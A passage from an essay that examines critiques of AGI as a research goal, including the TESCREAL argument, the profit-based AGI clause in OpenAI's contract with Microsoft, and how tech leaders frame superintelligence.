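The proposed replacement is also at least as vague as AGI. People who want superintelligence soon because it might cure diseases, and people who want to ban it because it might kill everyone, both want to benefit human beings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that researchers have established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs, and that people can settle disagreements about the common good through democratic debate. This works well for a hospital tool, which doctors can try out on a small scale, but less well for a machine that might cause human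 extinction, since nobody can test that risk in a trial.

One argument for a shared goal is that it inspires people and helps them work together. Salvaggio answers that the world has plenty of other ambitious problems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that strong agreement on one goal may be crucial in some cases, such as the climate crisis, but don't think researchers should start by assuming they need it.

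### The ideologies behind AGI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more hostile argument in 2024. They trace the pursuit of AGI to overlapping movements they call TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost with each second of delay in settling the stars is an example of longtermist reasoning.

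Gebru and Torres connect these movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI continues the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that it harms people who are already badly off while its supporters promise a utopia.

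In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to an earlier version of this argument. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and said it lumps together movements that disagree, including left-wing forms of transhumanism. The debate about superintelligence supports their point about disagreement. Yudkowsky, who helped found the Rationalist movement, wants a worldwide ban, while Amodei runs a company that builds ever more capable systems. Gebru and Torres could answer that both men treat superintelligence as the most important subject of our time, which has drawn talent and money towards it.

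A survey of ordinary researchers can't settle this. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Most AI researchers therefore don't seem to share a central concern of these movements. But Gebru and Torres are mainly interested in the people who founded and funded the leading companies, and early letters and funding records from those companies would be better evidence of what those people wanted.

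Even a complete history of these motives wouldn't show whether AGI is worth building. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which scientists still use because it works. And a company founded to benefit humanity may still do harm. Motives matter more when we decide whom to trust. If someone profits from the belief that AGI is near, we have a reason to ask for evidence from someone who doesn't.

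Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report it, engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which is hard to do with a system advertised as "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". The builders of an AGI wouldn't know, for example, whether a customer would use it to plan meals or run a power station.

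A company could test a general system separately for each use and allow only the uses it had tested. This would answer much of the objection, but it would also remove some of the reason for wanting a general system, which was that it could take on work nobody had planned for.

In the interview with Hendrix, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face said that powerful people use the story of AGI to promote the technology they already want. Salvaggio called AGI almost a form of faith, whether or not the people who talk about it believe in it. Neither offered evidence of what executives privately think. We can learn more from an agreement that gave two companies opposing financial interests in how AGI is defined.

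### Defining AGI in a contract

OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI differently from OpenAI's charter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite December 2024 reports that, under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

A profit threshold is a poor definition of general intelligence. A narrow program that designed a few extremely popular drugs might meet it, while a machine that could do every human job might not if competitors sold similar machines and kept prices close to costs.

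OpenAI and Microsoft needed the definition for their contract. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, the original "AGI clause" would have ended the exclusive deal if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. In such a dispute, a profit figure is easier to check than a claim about intelligence. iClarified (2026) reports that under a later version of the agreement, an independent panel would have decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The panel would still have needed a definition.

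In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. Its licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive and runs until 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who had followed the clause's history, took these words to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it had been dropped.

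The change shows that both companies preferred fixed dates to a milestone they might have disputed, not that OpenAI has given up on AGI. It also makes the public debate a little easier to follow, because neither company can now gain a contractual advantage by saying that a model is or isn't AGI.

If the profit test influenced what OpenAI built, it is a clear case of a goal lottery, since it would have favored profitable systems over useful ones that earn little. But the test was part of a contract, and OpenAI's engineers may never have thought about it. To find out whether it mattered, we would have to know whether OpenAI dropped or delayed useful projects because they wouldn't make enough money, and whether it would have done so without the test.

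### From AGI to superintelligence

*Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies with the stated goal of building AGI. Some business leaders have since adopted superintelligence as their goal. In January 2025, Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, joined Donald Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a huge investment in data centres. Hendrix reports that Son said AGI was coming very soon, but that the goal was superintelligence, which would solve problems that people had never thought they could solve.

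In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence", which would help each person pursue their own aims. He contrasted it with plans to use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. In Brynjolfsson's terms, he was promising augmentation rather than automation. But giving each person control of a machine doesn't limit what the machine can do. If it can do its owner's job, her employer can probably use a similar machine in her place.

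In November 2025, Suleyman announced that Microsoft would work towards "humanist superintelligence". He used the term for advanced AI that serves people and stays within limits, often by specializing in a field such as medical diagnosis. A system that outperformed every doctor at diagnosis and did nothing else would be too narrow to count as a superintelligence in the usual sense. Despite its name, Suleyman's proposal is closer to Drexler's collection of limited services than to Good's ultraintelligent machine.

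Meta and Microsoft both have a commercial reason to make their goals sound different from their competitors', and can do so at little cost. We can learn more from decisions that cost them a lot of money. If Meta refused to sell employers a profitable system for replacing staff, or Microsoft limited a general system that customers wanted, that would be good evidence that the company's stated purpose guided its work, though not that the purpose was the right one.

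In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. They warn that if the public doesn't help shape the work now, it may lose the chance. Governments can favour other goals through the research they fund, and the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed were much keener on government funding for AI in healthcare and education than in the military. But a company that funds its own research can ignore those preferences unless the law limits what it may build.
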